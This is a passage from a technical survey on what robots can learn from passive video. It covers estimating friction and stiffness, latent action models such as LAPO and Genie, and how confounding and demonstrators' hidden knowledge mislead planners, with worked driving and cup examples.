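On real clips, the formula's friction estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, which the researchers measured by dragging each object with a spring balance. The correlations for V-JEPA 2 and DynamiCrafter were 0.21 and 0.25, but rose to 0.73 and 0.80 when their read-outs were also trained on some real clips. The footage therefore contained enough information to estimate friction, and much of the models' poor performance came from the shift from simulated to real video. The pattern was similar for bounciness (0.87 for the formula, 0.37 for V-JEPA 2), but this comparison favours the formula because the "true" values came from the same height formula, applied by hand.

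Oscillations are the case with the clearest theory. For a weight on a damped spring, the motion follows

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0

where z is the displacement, γ₁ is the damping divided by the mass and γ₀ is the stiffness divided by the mass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, asked when raw pixels determine these two numbers for a learner that has to discover z for itself. They proved that one clip is enough if the weight swings back and forth and the clip covers two full periods. The reason is that the weight then passes through the same positions at least three times at different speeds, which rules out distorted versions of z. Something that creeps to rest without swinging, like a door on a stiff closer, passes each position too few times, and the learner needs three sufficiently different clips. The proof assumes that the picture changes only because z changes, though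 in simulated tests the method tolerated background noise and a shaky camera. And both numbers are ratios to the mass, as the symmetry requires.

Researchers have tried to automate such inferences for over a decade. Galileo, which Jiajun Wu and four co-authors presented in 2015, estimated the properties of filmed objects by combining deep learning with a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects move. In *PhysResponse*, Li and colleagues use a recent version of this idea. They replay a scene in a simulator with different values of one quantity until the simulated objects move like those in the video. On simulated test clips, the typical error was 3.6 per cent for gravity, 1.4 per cent for friction and 1.1 per cent for initial speed. These errors are small, but the method is given the scene's geometry, the camera and all the other physical settings, and the figures come from the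 clips that constrained each quantity best. Similar estimates are possible from carefully filmed real videos, for which *WorldBench* (2026) reports values of gravity, friction and viscosity close to or within the accepted ranges.

Estimates are much less accurate when programs get less help. *IRIS* (Khanbayov, Barhdadi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that were given the candidate equations but no labelled answers, using 240 clips of balls, cones and pendulums filmed in a laboratory. Damping was hard to recover throughout. When two pendulums collided, the better of two training methods misjudged the length of the ropes by between 1.1 and 3 metres. *IRIS* also found that an earlier program had zero error on gravity in some tests only because a bug kept it from changing its starting guess of 9.81. The same bug produced an error of 95 metres on a 45 cm pendulum.

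*SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) marks each quantity as determined or undetermined, which would suit a cautious planner. The system reconstructs just enough of a scene to measure the quantity in question, using falls and swings to set the scale where it can. On *QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark of questions about an object's size, speed or acceleration, the reconstruction determined only 47 of 158 answers, even though each question supplies one such quantity. The system also gives a best guess for every question. Its accuracy score was 0.781 on those 47 and 0.709 overall, against 0.624 for the best rival.

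Most AI models that answer questions about video have no such marking and rely heavily on what things usually look like. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) reports a test in which researchers multiplied every real-world measurement in a question by the same factor. The right answer changes by that factor, but the answers of eight models changed by less, and the models were most accurate near the objects' usual sizes. Guessing from usual sizes works well in a normal kitchen but fails for a toy car filmed up close.

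### Properties that stay hidden until something acts

An opaque cup standing on a table looks the same full or empty. A locked door looks like an unlocked one, a live wire looks like a dead one, and a shelf with a cracked bracket may look sound. These properties are dispositions, meaning they describe what an object would do if something acted on it, and a better camera won't reveal them until something does.

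Passive video contains many people acting on objects, and the results reveal some of the objects' physical properties. If somebody turns a handle and pulls, and the door stays shut, the door was locked or stuck. If a shelf holds 30 kg of books, it can bear at least 30 kg, although only a collapse would reveal its limit. A person carrying a full bucket leans away from it, and the lean shows roughly how heavy the bucket is compared with the person. Since we know roughly how much adults weigh, we can then estimate the bucket's weight in kilograms. It is harder to tell from video whether a wire is live, because few people film themselves touching one, although an electrician's tester may light up on camera.

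Such footage directly reveals the state of that particular object at that moment. Some of this information applies to other objects of the same kind, because glass breaks and ice is slippery everywhere. But whether a cup is full varies between cups and over time. For a robot facing an opaque cup, footage of other cups can provide at most a frequency, such as the share of cups people picked up that turned out to be full.

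The robot can find out by acting gently. Fazeli and colleagues note that a person can tell how full a coffee cup is by giving it a small push. One push can settle the missing mass factor for a whole scene, but every cup and every door needs its own test. For hidden states like these, the survey by Wu and colleagues seems closer to the truth than LeCun's view, since the need for interaction grows with the number of objects.

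### Watching somebody else's experiment

People face the same limits, and *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) measured how much acting helps them. Participants saw four pucks gliding around a simulated table for 45 seconds, then had to say which of two labelled pucks was heavier, if either, and whether the two attracted each other, repelled each other or did neither. Random guessing would get each question right a third of the time.

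There were 64 participants in three groups. The active group could grab pucks with the mouse and drag them, while the passive group watched the pucks move by themselves. Each member of the yoked group watched a recording of one active participant's session, with the mouse cursor visible. The yoked condition is very close to learning from passive video of other people.

| Correct answers | Passive | Active | Yoked |
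|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 46% | 58% | 45% |
| Force between the pucks | 61% | 73% | 63% |

The groups differed most in recognising repulsion, where the active group was right 90 per cent of the time and the passive group 53 per cent. Pucks that repel each other seldom come close enough for the force to show, so undisturbed motion contains little evidence of it. Active participants produced that evidence by pushing the pucks together.

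The yoked group saw the same events as the active group but did hardly better overall than the passive one. A second experiment with 120 people helps explain why. Active participants knew in advance whether they would be asked about mass or force, so they shook a puck to judge its mass or held two close together to test the force. On force, yoked participants who had the same question as the person they were watching got 73 per cent right, the same as the active group, while those who had the other question got 57 per cent. On mass, yoked participants with the same question got only 50 per cent right, against 61 for the active group. A heavy puck lags behind the mouse, and Bramley and colleagues suggest that knowing where one's own hand is about to go helps in interpreting the lag.

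Not all of this carries over to machines. Bramley and colleagues also built an ideal observer, a program given the simulator's laws, which compared each recording with all 2,187 possible combinations of masses and forces. Its estimates were more certain for mass than for force, the reverse of the human pattern, and the passive recordings gave it about as much information about mass as the active ones. People therefore failed to use evidence about mass that was present in the undisturbed motion, and a good enough video model might do better. But the active recordings did contain more evidence about force, and a better model can't recover a repulsion from pucks that never came near each other.

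| Property | Footage needed | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | A collision or other visible interaction | Kilograms, unless one mass or force is known |
| Size | A fall or swing with known g and frame rate, or an object of known size | The size of things at other, unknown distances |
| Sliding friction | A slide to a halt, with known g, length and frame rate, or with a fall alongside | Any upper limit on static friction, if nothing slips |
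| Bounciness | A drop and rebound, seen from the side | Bounces off other surfaces |
| Stiffness and damping | Two full swings, or three varied clips if nothing swings | Both values except relative to the mass |
| Strength of a shelf | Somebody loading it | The breaking point, unless it collapses |
| Full, locked or live | Somebody lifting, trying or testing that object | The state of other objects, and of the same one later |

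## Can the missing actions be worked out from the video?

Passive video has no action labels, but most actions leave visible traces. If a hand touches a cup in one frame and the cup is 5 cm further right in the next, somebody probably pushed it. Latent action learning tries to use these traces by training a model to compare neighbouring frames and learn a code for whatever made the second differ from the first.

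### Two models and a narrow channel

The method that most later work builds on is LAPO, short for latent action policies, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in *Learning to Act Without Actions* (2023). It goes like this:

1. An inverse model receives the current frame x and the next frame x′, and outputs a code z = f(x, x′).
2. A forward model receives x and z, but not x′, and outputs a prediction of the next frame, g(x, z).
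3. Training adjusts both models together to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the real next frame, averaged over the whole video: loss = average of ‖x′ − g(x, z)‖².
4. The inverse model labels every step of the video with a code, and a third network learns to imitate the expert on film by predicting the next code from the current frame.
5. A small labelled dataset trains a decoder that turns codes into real commands.

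The inverse model receives the next frame as input, so it could copy that frame into the code. LAPO prevents this with vector quantisation, which restricts the code to combinations of entries from a limited list. The forward model already has the current frame, so a small code is most useful when it carries only what that frame doesn't reveal. In a game with fixed rules, that is mostly which button the player pressed.

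Schmidt and Jiang trained LAPO separately on 16 video games, using about 8 million frames of play by an expert program. In most of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the real buttons, although training had used no labels. With fewer than 256 labelled steps, the decoded policy played as well as a program that had practised for 4 million steps. Further labels helped less and less, probably because one code could stand for different buttons in different situations. The clusters were also more fragmented in games that show only part of the level, where the code has to describe the scenery about to scroll into view as well as the player's move.

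Actions with delayed effects cause another problem, because the inverse model produces a code when the effect appears rather than when the action happens. If somebody turns a hidden knob and a pan boils over ten minutes later, the frames show no change for it to encode until the pan boils over.

Genie, which Bruce and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the same idea on a larger scale, also to video games. A user picks a code at each step and the model generates the next frame, so the codes work like the buttons of a game controller. This is closer to what a planner needs than LAPO's imitation. LAPO's decoder goes from codes to commands, but a planner starts with a candidate command and has to find its code before the forward model can predict anything.

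### The television that changes channel

These successes come from games in which the player causes most of the changes. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives a simple example of what can go wrong elsewhere. A video shows a television that occasionally changes channel. The television may be broken, or someone off camera may have a remote control.

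Suppose the channel changes in half of all minutes. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Chance of a change after a press | Chance of a change without a press | How often somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working set and remote | 1 | 0 | Half the time |
| Unreliable set and remote | 3/4 | 1/4 | Half the time |
| Broken set, useless remote | 1/2 | 1/2 | Any amount |

All three produce the same video, but a robot that picks up the remote and presses the button will change the channel with probability 1, 3/4 or 1/2, depending on which is true. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that causal models can produce the same video and still disagree about an action's effect, even when the video shows the action, and here the action isn't visible.

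LAPO would treat the channel change as something an agent can choose, even if a fault in the television caused it. With one code for "the channel changed" and another for "it stayed the same", the forward model predicts every frame perfectly, so the training loss is zero whichever explanation is true.

The same thing can happen with a risky action. Say a certain push makes a cup slide four times in five and fall once in five. The inverse model's input includes the outcome of each push, so it can use one code for "pushed and slid" and another for "pushed and fell". A planner that searches over codes would pick the first code and rate the push as safe. Schmidt and Jiang list randomness among LAPO's limitations and suggest that larger datasets might help. They mean noise that makes useful information harder to compress, and more data may well help with that, but it wouldn't help with the television.

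### When the codes are guaranteed to match

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, worked out conditions under which this kind of training must succeed. The setting has a finite list of actions, and the current frame and the action together determine the next frame exactly. This excludes the broken television from the start. Lachapelle adds a penalty for uncertain codes to LAPO's loss and proves that, with unlimited data and at least as many codes as actions, each action gets a code of its own that means the same thing everywhere. The proof needs four assumptions:

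1. **Continuity.** For each action, a small change in the current frame makes only a small change in the next one.
2. **Distinct effects.** Two different actions never lead from the same frame to the same next frame.
3. **Connected situations.** The situations in which people take a given action form a single region without gaps.
4. **Overlap.** For any two actions, the regions in which people take them have at least one situation in common.

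The third assumption keeps each code's meaning the same throughout a connected region. Suppose the footage shows people turning left and right in kitchens and in garages, but not in any settings in between. Code 1 could then mean "left" in kitchens and "right" in garages, and the predictions would still be perfect. This can't happen within a connected region, because the code would have to switch abruptly from one meaning to the other.

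The fourth stops two actions from sharing a code. If people in the videos always lift full glasses and always slide empty ones, one code can serve for both actions, because the forward model's input shows whether the glass is full. The model then could not represent sliding a full glass, which a planner might consider.

Lachapelle also gives two examples of how training can fail without such restrictions. If the code can be as large as a frame, the inverse model can copy the next frame into it, and the loss is zero even though the code contains nothing useful about the action. If the videos show an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the forward model can predict the next frame from the current one and ignore the code. So the more consistently skilled people act, the less their videos show about the alternatives.

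Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine which code belongs to which command, so some labelled data is still needed. It also doesn't cover actions that nobody took.

### Learning from viewers who differ

Schur's solution to the television problem is to compare viewers. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the set is the likely cause. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, those viewers must be doing something, provided that they all have the same set and can affect it only through their actions. The viewer's identity then works like the ringing phone in the kitchen example, which changed how often people pushed cups, except that in the kitchen the pushes were recorded.

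In any given situation, the video of viewer v shows a mixture:

P(next frame | viewer v) = Σ P(action | viewer v) × P(next frame | action)

The sum runs over the possible actions. Only the left side is visible, and usually many combinations of habits and effects would produce it. Schur chooses the combination in which the actions' effects span the smallest volume. The 2026 theorem states that this recovers the true effects and habits, up to a relabelling of the actions, if the number of actions is known, no action's effect is a mixture of the others', and the viewers' habits are "sufficiently scattered". If the effects also vary continuously over a connected space of situations, each label refers to the same action in every situation, and a few labelled examples are enough to identify those actions.

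"Sufficiently scattered" turns out to be a strong requirement. Take a set that always changes channel when somebody presses the button and never otherwise. In any given minute, a restless viewer presses with probability 0.9 and a patient one with probability 0.2. These habits are very different, and yet the method gets the wrong answer:

| | Truth | Minimum-volume solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a change after action 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
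| Chance of a change after action 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Restless viewer takes action 1 | 90% of the time | Always |
| Patient viewer takes action 1 | 20% of the time | Never |
| Volume | 1 | 0.7 |

With only two outcomes, the volume is the difference between the chances of a channel change under the two actions. Schur's formula squares this difference, which doesn't affect the choice of solution. The video shows the channel changing 90 per cent of the time for one viewer and 20 per cent for the other. Both figures must lie between the chances for the two actions, so those chances must differ by at least 70 percentage points. The method picks the solution that reaches this minimum, so it returns 90 and 20 per cent as the effects of the actions, although each figure reflects one viewer's mix of pressing and not pressing.

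This agrees with the paper's definition. Write each viewer's habits as a pair of probabilities, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and consider every pair of numbers that can be made by adding positive multiples of them. The definition requires these combinations to cover the whole cone

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) × ‖x‖

where k is the number of actions and ‖x‖ is the length of x. For two actions, squaring both sides leaves 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0, so the cone is the entire quadrant in which neither number is negative, including its edges. A combination reaches an edge only if some viewer's habits already lie on it, as (1, 0) or (0, 1) would. So for each of the two actions, there must be a viewer who always takes it in that situation. (The printed definition applies the cone to the rows of the table of habits and the proof applies it to the columns, but these two viewers fail either way.)

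With three or more actions, the condition requires that, for each action, someone never takes it in that situation, but that person can vary among the other actions. For three actions, six people would be enough if each used only two of the actions, in a ratio of three to one, and together they covered all six such combinations.

Blending is a safety problem because it makes actions look more alike than they are. Suppose that pushing a cup makes it fall half the time and lifting it never does. One person pushes it 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and both lift it otherwise. The minimum-volume solution puts the risk of a fall at 45 per cent for pushing and 10 per cent for lifting. A planner using these estimates would still prefer lifting, but it would underestimate the risk of pushing and might reject lifting as too risky.

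Internet video rarely meets the other conditions either. A channel name may reveal who is on film, but different people film in different kitchens, with different tables and cups, so their identity affects the outcome through the setting as well as through their actions. Schur proposes a training objective based on the theorem, but the evidence for it so far is mathematical.

### Geese, diamonds and a shaking camera

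Most real scenes contain movement unrelated to the person whose actions we want to recover. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) give the example of geese wandering behind somebody on a path in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a common procedure in which engineers train an encoder on video, freeze it, and let an agent learn a task using only the encoder's summary of each frame.

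This can work if the video contains nothing like the geese. Misra and colleagues proved that learning to predict future frames recovers the state of the scene from a reasonable amount of video, as long as the video covers the possible states and those states lead to different futures. Random flicker does no serious harm if it is independent from one frame to the next.

Unrelated things that move predictably are much worse. The paper's example is a picture of many identical mazes, each with somebody moving through it, where the agent will control only one. Suppose there are nine mazes with 100 positions each. An agent that knows which maze matters needs to track only 100 possibilities. The video doesn't show which maze that will be, so an encoder that is safe for every case must track all nine at once, which means 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, possibilities.

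The theorem shows that for any compact encoder trained on video alone and then frozen, there is an environment in which the reward of an agent using it falls short of the best possible by more than ε. "Compact" here means having at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) distinct states, or about 17 million for a shortfall of 0.01. Neither more video nor more practice with the frozen encoder helps. An agent that learned from its own experience, without the encoder, could master the same environment efficiently.

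This is a worst case, and it depends on the encoder being both compact and frozen. An agent that could still see all nine mazes could find out which one it was in by taking a few steps. But Misra and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to latent actions, since a code may describe the geese if they account for more of the change between frames than the person does. The researchers expect latent actions to work in simpler cases such as 3D games, where the player's movement changes most of the picture.

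Their experiments fit this account. They trained agents in a small grid world and two versions of a first-person shooting game, with and without ten coloured diamonds drifting across the picture. One encoder was trained to tell whether two frames came from the same stretch of video. It worked well without the diamonds but failed completely with them, probably because it could do its training task using the diamonds alone. An encoder trained to predict future frames did better, but in the grid world its results became much worse as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. The best results on every task came from ACRO, which is trained to predict the recorded action from a pair of frames. The diamonds don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push its encoder to represent them.

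In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested latent actions on videos of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid. The bodies ran, hopped or walked in front of moving backgrounds while the camera shook and their colours changed. The latent actions LAPO learned contained little information about the true actions. A policy built on them did worse than one trained only to imitate the few labelled examples.

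Nikulin and colleagues then improved the method by letting the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, no longer training the forward model to reproduce pixels, and widening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The codes became eight times better, as measured by the error of a simple read-out that recovers the true action from the code. But the resulting policies were at most about twice as good. The wider code contained the action along with nearly everything else that had changed between frames, and the policy had to learn to predict all of it.

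Using labels earlier made a larger difference. LAPO normally uses its labelled data only at the end, to train the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels while the model was still learning the codes, so that training favoured changes related to the body's actions. With 2.5 per cent of the data labelled, the policy achieved 44 per cent of the score of one trained on a fully labelled dataset, about four times what it achieved without the early use of labels.

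Artificial backgrounds may not resemble the distractions in real video, so labels could matter more or less in practice than these figures suggest. The study also raises a more basic problem with training strictly on passive video. Without any action labels, engineers have no direct way to check whether the codes represent actions at all. Nikulin and colleagues could tune their method only because the simulator had recorded the true actions.

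### Latent actions from YouTube

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) went further and used ordinary internet video, with people dancing, cars driving into view and moving cameras. They trained their world model to predict V-JEPA 2's summary of the next frame instead of the frame's pixels.

They compared three ways of limiting the code: choosing it from a fixed list, adding noise to it, and pushing most of its numbers towards zero. The fixed list did worst on this material. When a man walked into a room, the model with the list predicted a moving blob, while the other two predicted a recognisable person. Nikulin and colleagues had also dropped the list because it made the codes worse, even with a plain background. Schmidt and Jiang, however, had found it important. The likely reason is that a game has a handful of buttons, while a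 body can move in a continuous range of ways. Lachapelle's theorem assumes a finite list of actions, so it supports using such codes for games more than for YouTube videos.

Garrido and colleagues spliced unrelated clips together to check whether the codes were just copies of the next frame. The prediction error at least doubled at the cut, whereas copied frames would have made the frame after the cut as easy to predict as any other. They also applied codes from one video to another. A code from a clip of a man walking left made one of two people in a second clip walk left, the one standing in the same part of the picture. No single body appears in all internet videos, so the codes describe movement at a place in the image, relative to the camera.

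In one of these transfers, the researchers applied the walking man's code to a video of a ball in flight, and the predicted ball stopped in mid-air and moved left. This shows that the code captures movement in general, which was the purpose of the test, but also that the model will predict a movement that nothing in the scene could cause. A planner that searched over codes directly could choose such a future, a limitation that *CLAW* also reports. Garrido and colleagues describe planning in the space of codes as an open problem.

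Their own planner searches over real robot commands instead. A small network, trained on labelled robot recordings, translates each command into a code. The network also needs the scene as input, because the same arm movement goes left in the image from one camera position and right from another. When the researchers left the scene out, the network ended up producing a code that meant no movement.

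They then gave the planner a starting picture and a goal picture, taken three steps apart in recordings of a robot arm, and compared the movement it planned with the arm's actual movement.

| Planner | Average error |
|---|---|
| YouTube model, best version | 0.10 m |
| YouTube model, codes from a fixed list | 0.14 m |
| YouTube model, most restricted codes | 0.49 m |
| V-JEPA 2's own planner, trained with action labels | 0.15 m |
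| Best planner based on V-JEPA 2, trained with action labels | 0.05 m |

This is an impressive result, since the world model learned only from passive video, and action labels entered only through the translator. It supports the view of LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, that interaction is mainly needed to connect a good model to motors. The test was narrow, though. The three steps covered less than a second, the task was to move the arm to a position, and no robot carried out the plans. An error of 10 cm would also be enough to knock over a cup. Training on more video did not clearly improve the planning, although training for longer did.

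The score also can't show what would have happened if the arm had done something else, because the recordings contain only what it did. Kim recommends testing latent-action models on substituted actions and on deliberate interventions on objects.

### From a human hand to a robot's gripper

The translator in that experiment learned from recordings of the robot itself. Many engineers would like to do without these recordings and take the actions from videos of people, by tracking the hands and converting their movements into robot commands. This conversion is called retargeting. In a typical version, one program estimates the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame. Another places the robot's gripper where the hand was and uses the distance between thumb and fingers to set how wide the jaws open. It then calculates the joint angles that would produce this pose.

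Each of these steps can introduce errors. A single camera leaves the scale of the scene uncertain, the cup hides some of the fingers, and a two-jaw gripper can't reproduce everything a hand does. Grip force is also invisible, so two clips of a hand around a paper cup can look almost the same even though one grip, copied by a stiffer gripper, would crush the cup and the other wouldn't.

The evidence on whether actions carry over between bodies is mixed. Nikulin and colleagues mention a system called LAPA, which learned latent actions from videos of human hands and, after training on some robot data, outperformed a model trained on labelled robot demonstrations. But in their own test, they learned latent actions from three of the simulated bodies and used them to control the fourth, with distracting backgrounds. This worked no better than ignoring the other bodies and imitating the labelled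 examples of the fourth. They suggest that hand tracking could stand in for action labels in video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, which would at least direct the latent actions towards the hands rather than the background.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that the effect of an intervention is generally not identified when the actions are inferred from video of people. Even with recorded actions, it is identified only if, as with the adjustment formula, the action and outcome have no hidden common cause and the data cover the actions in question. A laboratory robot can come close to meeting these conditions because its computer records every command and the information used to choose it. In video of people, the actions are inferred by another learned model, which makes mistakes, and the recorded history differs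 from the information the robot's controller will have.

They add that this holds even if researchers can reset the scene and try again. Suppose a model trained on human video predicts that closing the hand and lifting will raise a cup, and a robot that follows the plan drops it. The prediction may have been right for the human grip, while the retargeting made the robot's grip too weak. A hundred repetitions would show how often the combination of model and retargeting fails, but not whether the model correctly predicts the effects of a grip. That failure rate may be all the owners of a particular robot need for a particular task, but it stops being valid when somebody changes the gripper or the tracking software, even if the world model stays the same.

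Recovering the actions perfectly would solve only part of the problem. The video would then resemble the shop manager's log, which included every order but still led to the wrong conclusion about what ordering does. Yu and colleagues' condition about hidden causes would still have to hold, and whether it does depends on why the people on film acted as they did.

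## What goes wrong when the people filmed had reasons for what they did?

Suppose now that every clip comes with an exact record of the actions. A driver on a slip road wants to join a busy lane, and another car is coming up in that lane. Half of the drivers in the lane will make room and half won't. The merging driver can usually tell which, from a glance that the camera doesn't catch. When the other driver is going to yield, the merging driver goes ahead 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise only 5 per cent of the time. With these invented figures, 1,000 encounters look like this:

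| | Other car will yield | Other car won't yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver merges | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Driver waits | 25 | 475 | 500 |

A model trained on the film learns from the top row:

P(yield | merge) = 475 / 500 = 95%

A planner that can't see the glance and merges regardless meets all 1,000 cars, of which 500 will yield:

P(yield | do(merge)) = 500 / 1,000 = 50%

Suppose a clean merge scores 1 point, waiting scores 0, and cutting in front of a car that won't yield loses 10. Suppose also that merging doesn't change the other driver's mind. If 95% of drivers yield, as in the film, merging has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points, so the planner merges every time. But only 50% yield to the planner, so it actually averages 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 points per attempt.

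The film has plenty of merges, so a shortage of examples isn't the problem. Nor is it enough to blame the hidden glance. As *WhatIf* (2026) points out, information missing from the record confounds an action's effect only if it also influenced the choice of action. On a dark night when the merging drivers can't see the glance either, they have to guess, and the film gives the correct 50 per cent. The error comes from the drivers' skill:

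| Drivers judge the other car correctly | Other car yields in filmed merges | Other car yields if the planner always merges | Filmed merges in front of a car that won't yield, per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 100 |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 25 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Better drivers make merging look safer than it is for the planner, and they also leave fewer clips of it going wrong.

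Copying the drivers instead of planning doesn't avoid this problem. Without the glance, an imitator can learn only that people merge half the time, so it merges at random and cuts in front of 250 unyielding cars per 1,000 encounters, ten times as many as the people it copies. Some robots predict a future video, then infer the action that would lead to it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that, with ideal training on the same recordings, this method produces the same action probabilities as plain imitation.

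### A plan that gives away the answer

Predictions can mislead a driving planner even when the cameras capture everything. Planners often need to know, in the words of *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Models usually learn to answer this from recordings, by predicting one car's path given the other car's entire future path.

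Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, explain why this is risky. The recorded driver kept adjusting to the other car, so the later part of the path contains information about what the other car had already done. A driver who accelerates straight through a junction, for example, has probably seen the other car slow down, so a model given the whole path can infer that the other car yielded. Tang and colleagues liken its prediction to the behaviour of a human driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

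They simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the robot would normally have given way. Instead, it planned to accelerate hard to 10 m/s. According to the conditional prediction, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations in which the robot carried out the plan whatever the human did. The human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise began braking much later than predicted.

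They found the same leak in Trajectron++, a published model for predicting traffic. They divided a six-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other cars' first two seconds. The second and third parts happen after those two seconds, so they shouldn't help at all, but each helped about a third as much as the first. Blocking the faulty input removed nearly all of the improvement from these later parts. It also made the model look worse, because the plan now improved one standard accuracy score by only 4.8 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent before. Developers who choose between models by their accuracy on recordings will therefore tend to choose a model with the leak.

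Driving planners still use predictions that depend on the planned path. *INTERACT* (2026) makes these predictions with a model that generates movements step by step, which should make it easier to keep later moves from influencing earlier predictions. But this wouldn't help on the slip road, where the glance comes before the merge.

### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

A model can also go wrong after it has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random. Because every choice in the recordings was followed by a prize, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

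Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and distinguish it from the usual problem of confounded data. The model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence about the world, as if someone with the expert's knowledge had made it. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, do(a), and learn only from what happens next.

The paper uses a game with five levers to show how the mistake can build up. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model has learned all this but doesn't know which lever is best, and it happens to pull lever 3. If it counts its own pull as the expert's, the probability it assigns to lever 3 being best rises from 20 to 60 per cent before it has seen any result. If the lever then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33 per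 cent, still above where it started, when it should be about 8 per cent. In one of the paper's runs, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds although lever 1 was the best. In all three runs that treated pulls as interventions, the model ended up mostly pulling lever 1.

On the slip road, a robot making this mistake would start to merge, take its own merge as a sign that the other car was yielding, and perhaps be slow to pull back. A larger dataset wouldn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge still affects how often each sequence occurs.

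### Would better sensors help?

A camera that recorded the glance would solve the merging problem as described. One could adjust for the glance and get 50 per cent, and a robot with such a camera could wait for a yielding car, as people do. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect self-delusion to matter little when observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. But drivers also rely on the sound of an engine, the feel of the wheel and their memory of the same junction last week. A laboratory can try to record whatever its robot operators rely on, but nobody can do that for videos already on the internet.

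More information can also make a learner worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. If the dashboard is covered, the network learns to brake for pedestrians instead.

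De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the learner mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which networks given the car's recent path as an extra input predicted the driver's actions better on unseen recordings than networks without it. But when they drove, they had an average of 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the others. De Haan and colleagues propose a solution that requires interaction, in which the learner either tries out policies based on different possible causes or asks an expert what to do in selected situations.

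Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, try to do without either. They study world action models, which use the same internal summary of a scene to predict what will happen and to choose an action. If a robot is stacking blocks on a tablecloth, the summary has to include the tablecloth because it will be in the next frame, but the tablecloth shouldn't affect how the robot stacks the blocks. They therefore penalise the model for basing its actions on too many parts of the summary. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the demonstrations using as few parts as possible bases its actions only on what caused the demonstrator's actions.

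In simulated kitchens, this nearly doubled the average success rate of Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model. On a real robot, the modified model stacked cubes in most of its 50 trials, while the unmodified model did so in fewer than half. On the four kitchen tasks where the modified model did best, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time. That fell to 60 per cent when the action part could use only the image regions the method had selected, and to 25 per cent when it could use only the same number of random regions.

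This is good evidence that demonstrations alone can help sort relevant details from irrelevant ones. But the demonstrations need action labels, and the proof assumes that the camera image determines the full state of the scene. That rules out the slip road case, where the image doesn't show what the driver acted on. The proof also assumes that any combination of scene variables can occur, so it doesn't apply if a red tablecloth always appears with the same arrangement of blocks.

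### What skilled people don't film

If the camera records the glance and the drivers read it perfectly, no hidden cause remains, but no clips show anybody merging in front of a car that won't yield, just as the clinic had no records of young patients on treatment A. Yu proves that hidden causes and missing coverage are separate problems, either of which can leave an action's effect undetermined. Better sensors can fix the first problem and expose the second, because skilled people's choices become more predictable as a recording captures more of what they respond to.

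Predictable behaviour can make a model ignore recorded actions as well as latent ones. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how an action-conditioned model can become a predictor of habits in this way. When a planner uses the model to simulate steering into a barrier, the model predicts that the car will stay in its lane, as cars in the training data do.

Robot models show a similar bias towards success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test based on a real, failed attempt to lift a milk carton. The instruction specified a failed attempt, but the model generated a video of a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model having seen mostly successful lifts in training.

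The best-known remedy is to add clumsy behaviour to the training data. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReSim* that driving models trained only on competent drivers wrongly predict safe futures. They combined 4 million clips from online driving videos with 85,000 real clips with action labels and 88,000 clips from a driving simulator. In some of the simulated clips a competent program drove, and in others the steering and speed were random, which led to collisions and cars leaving the road.

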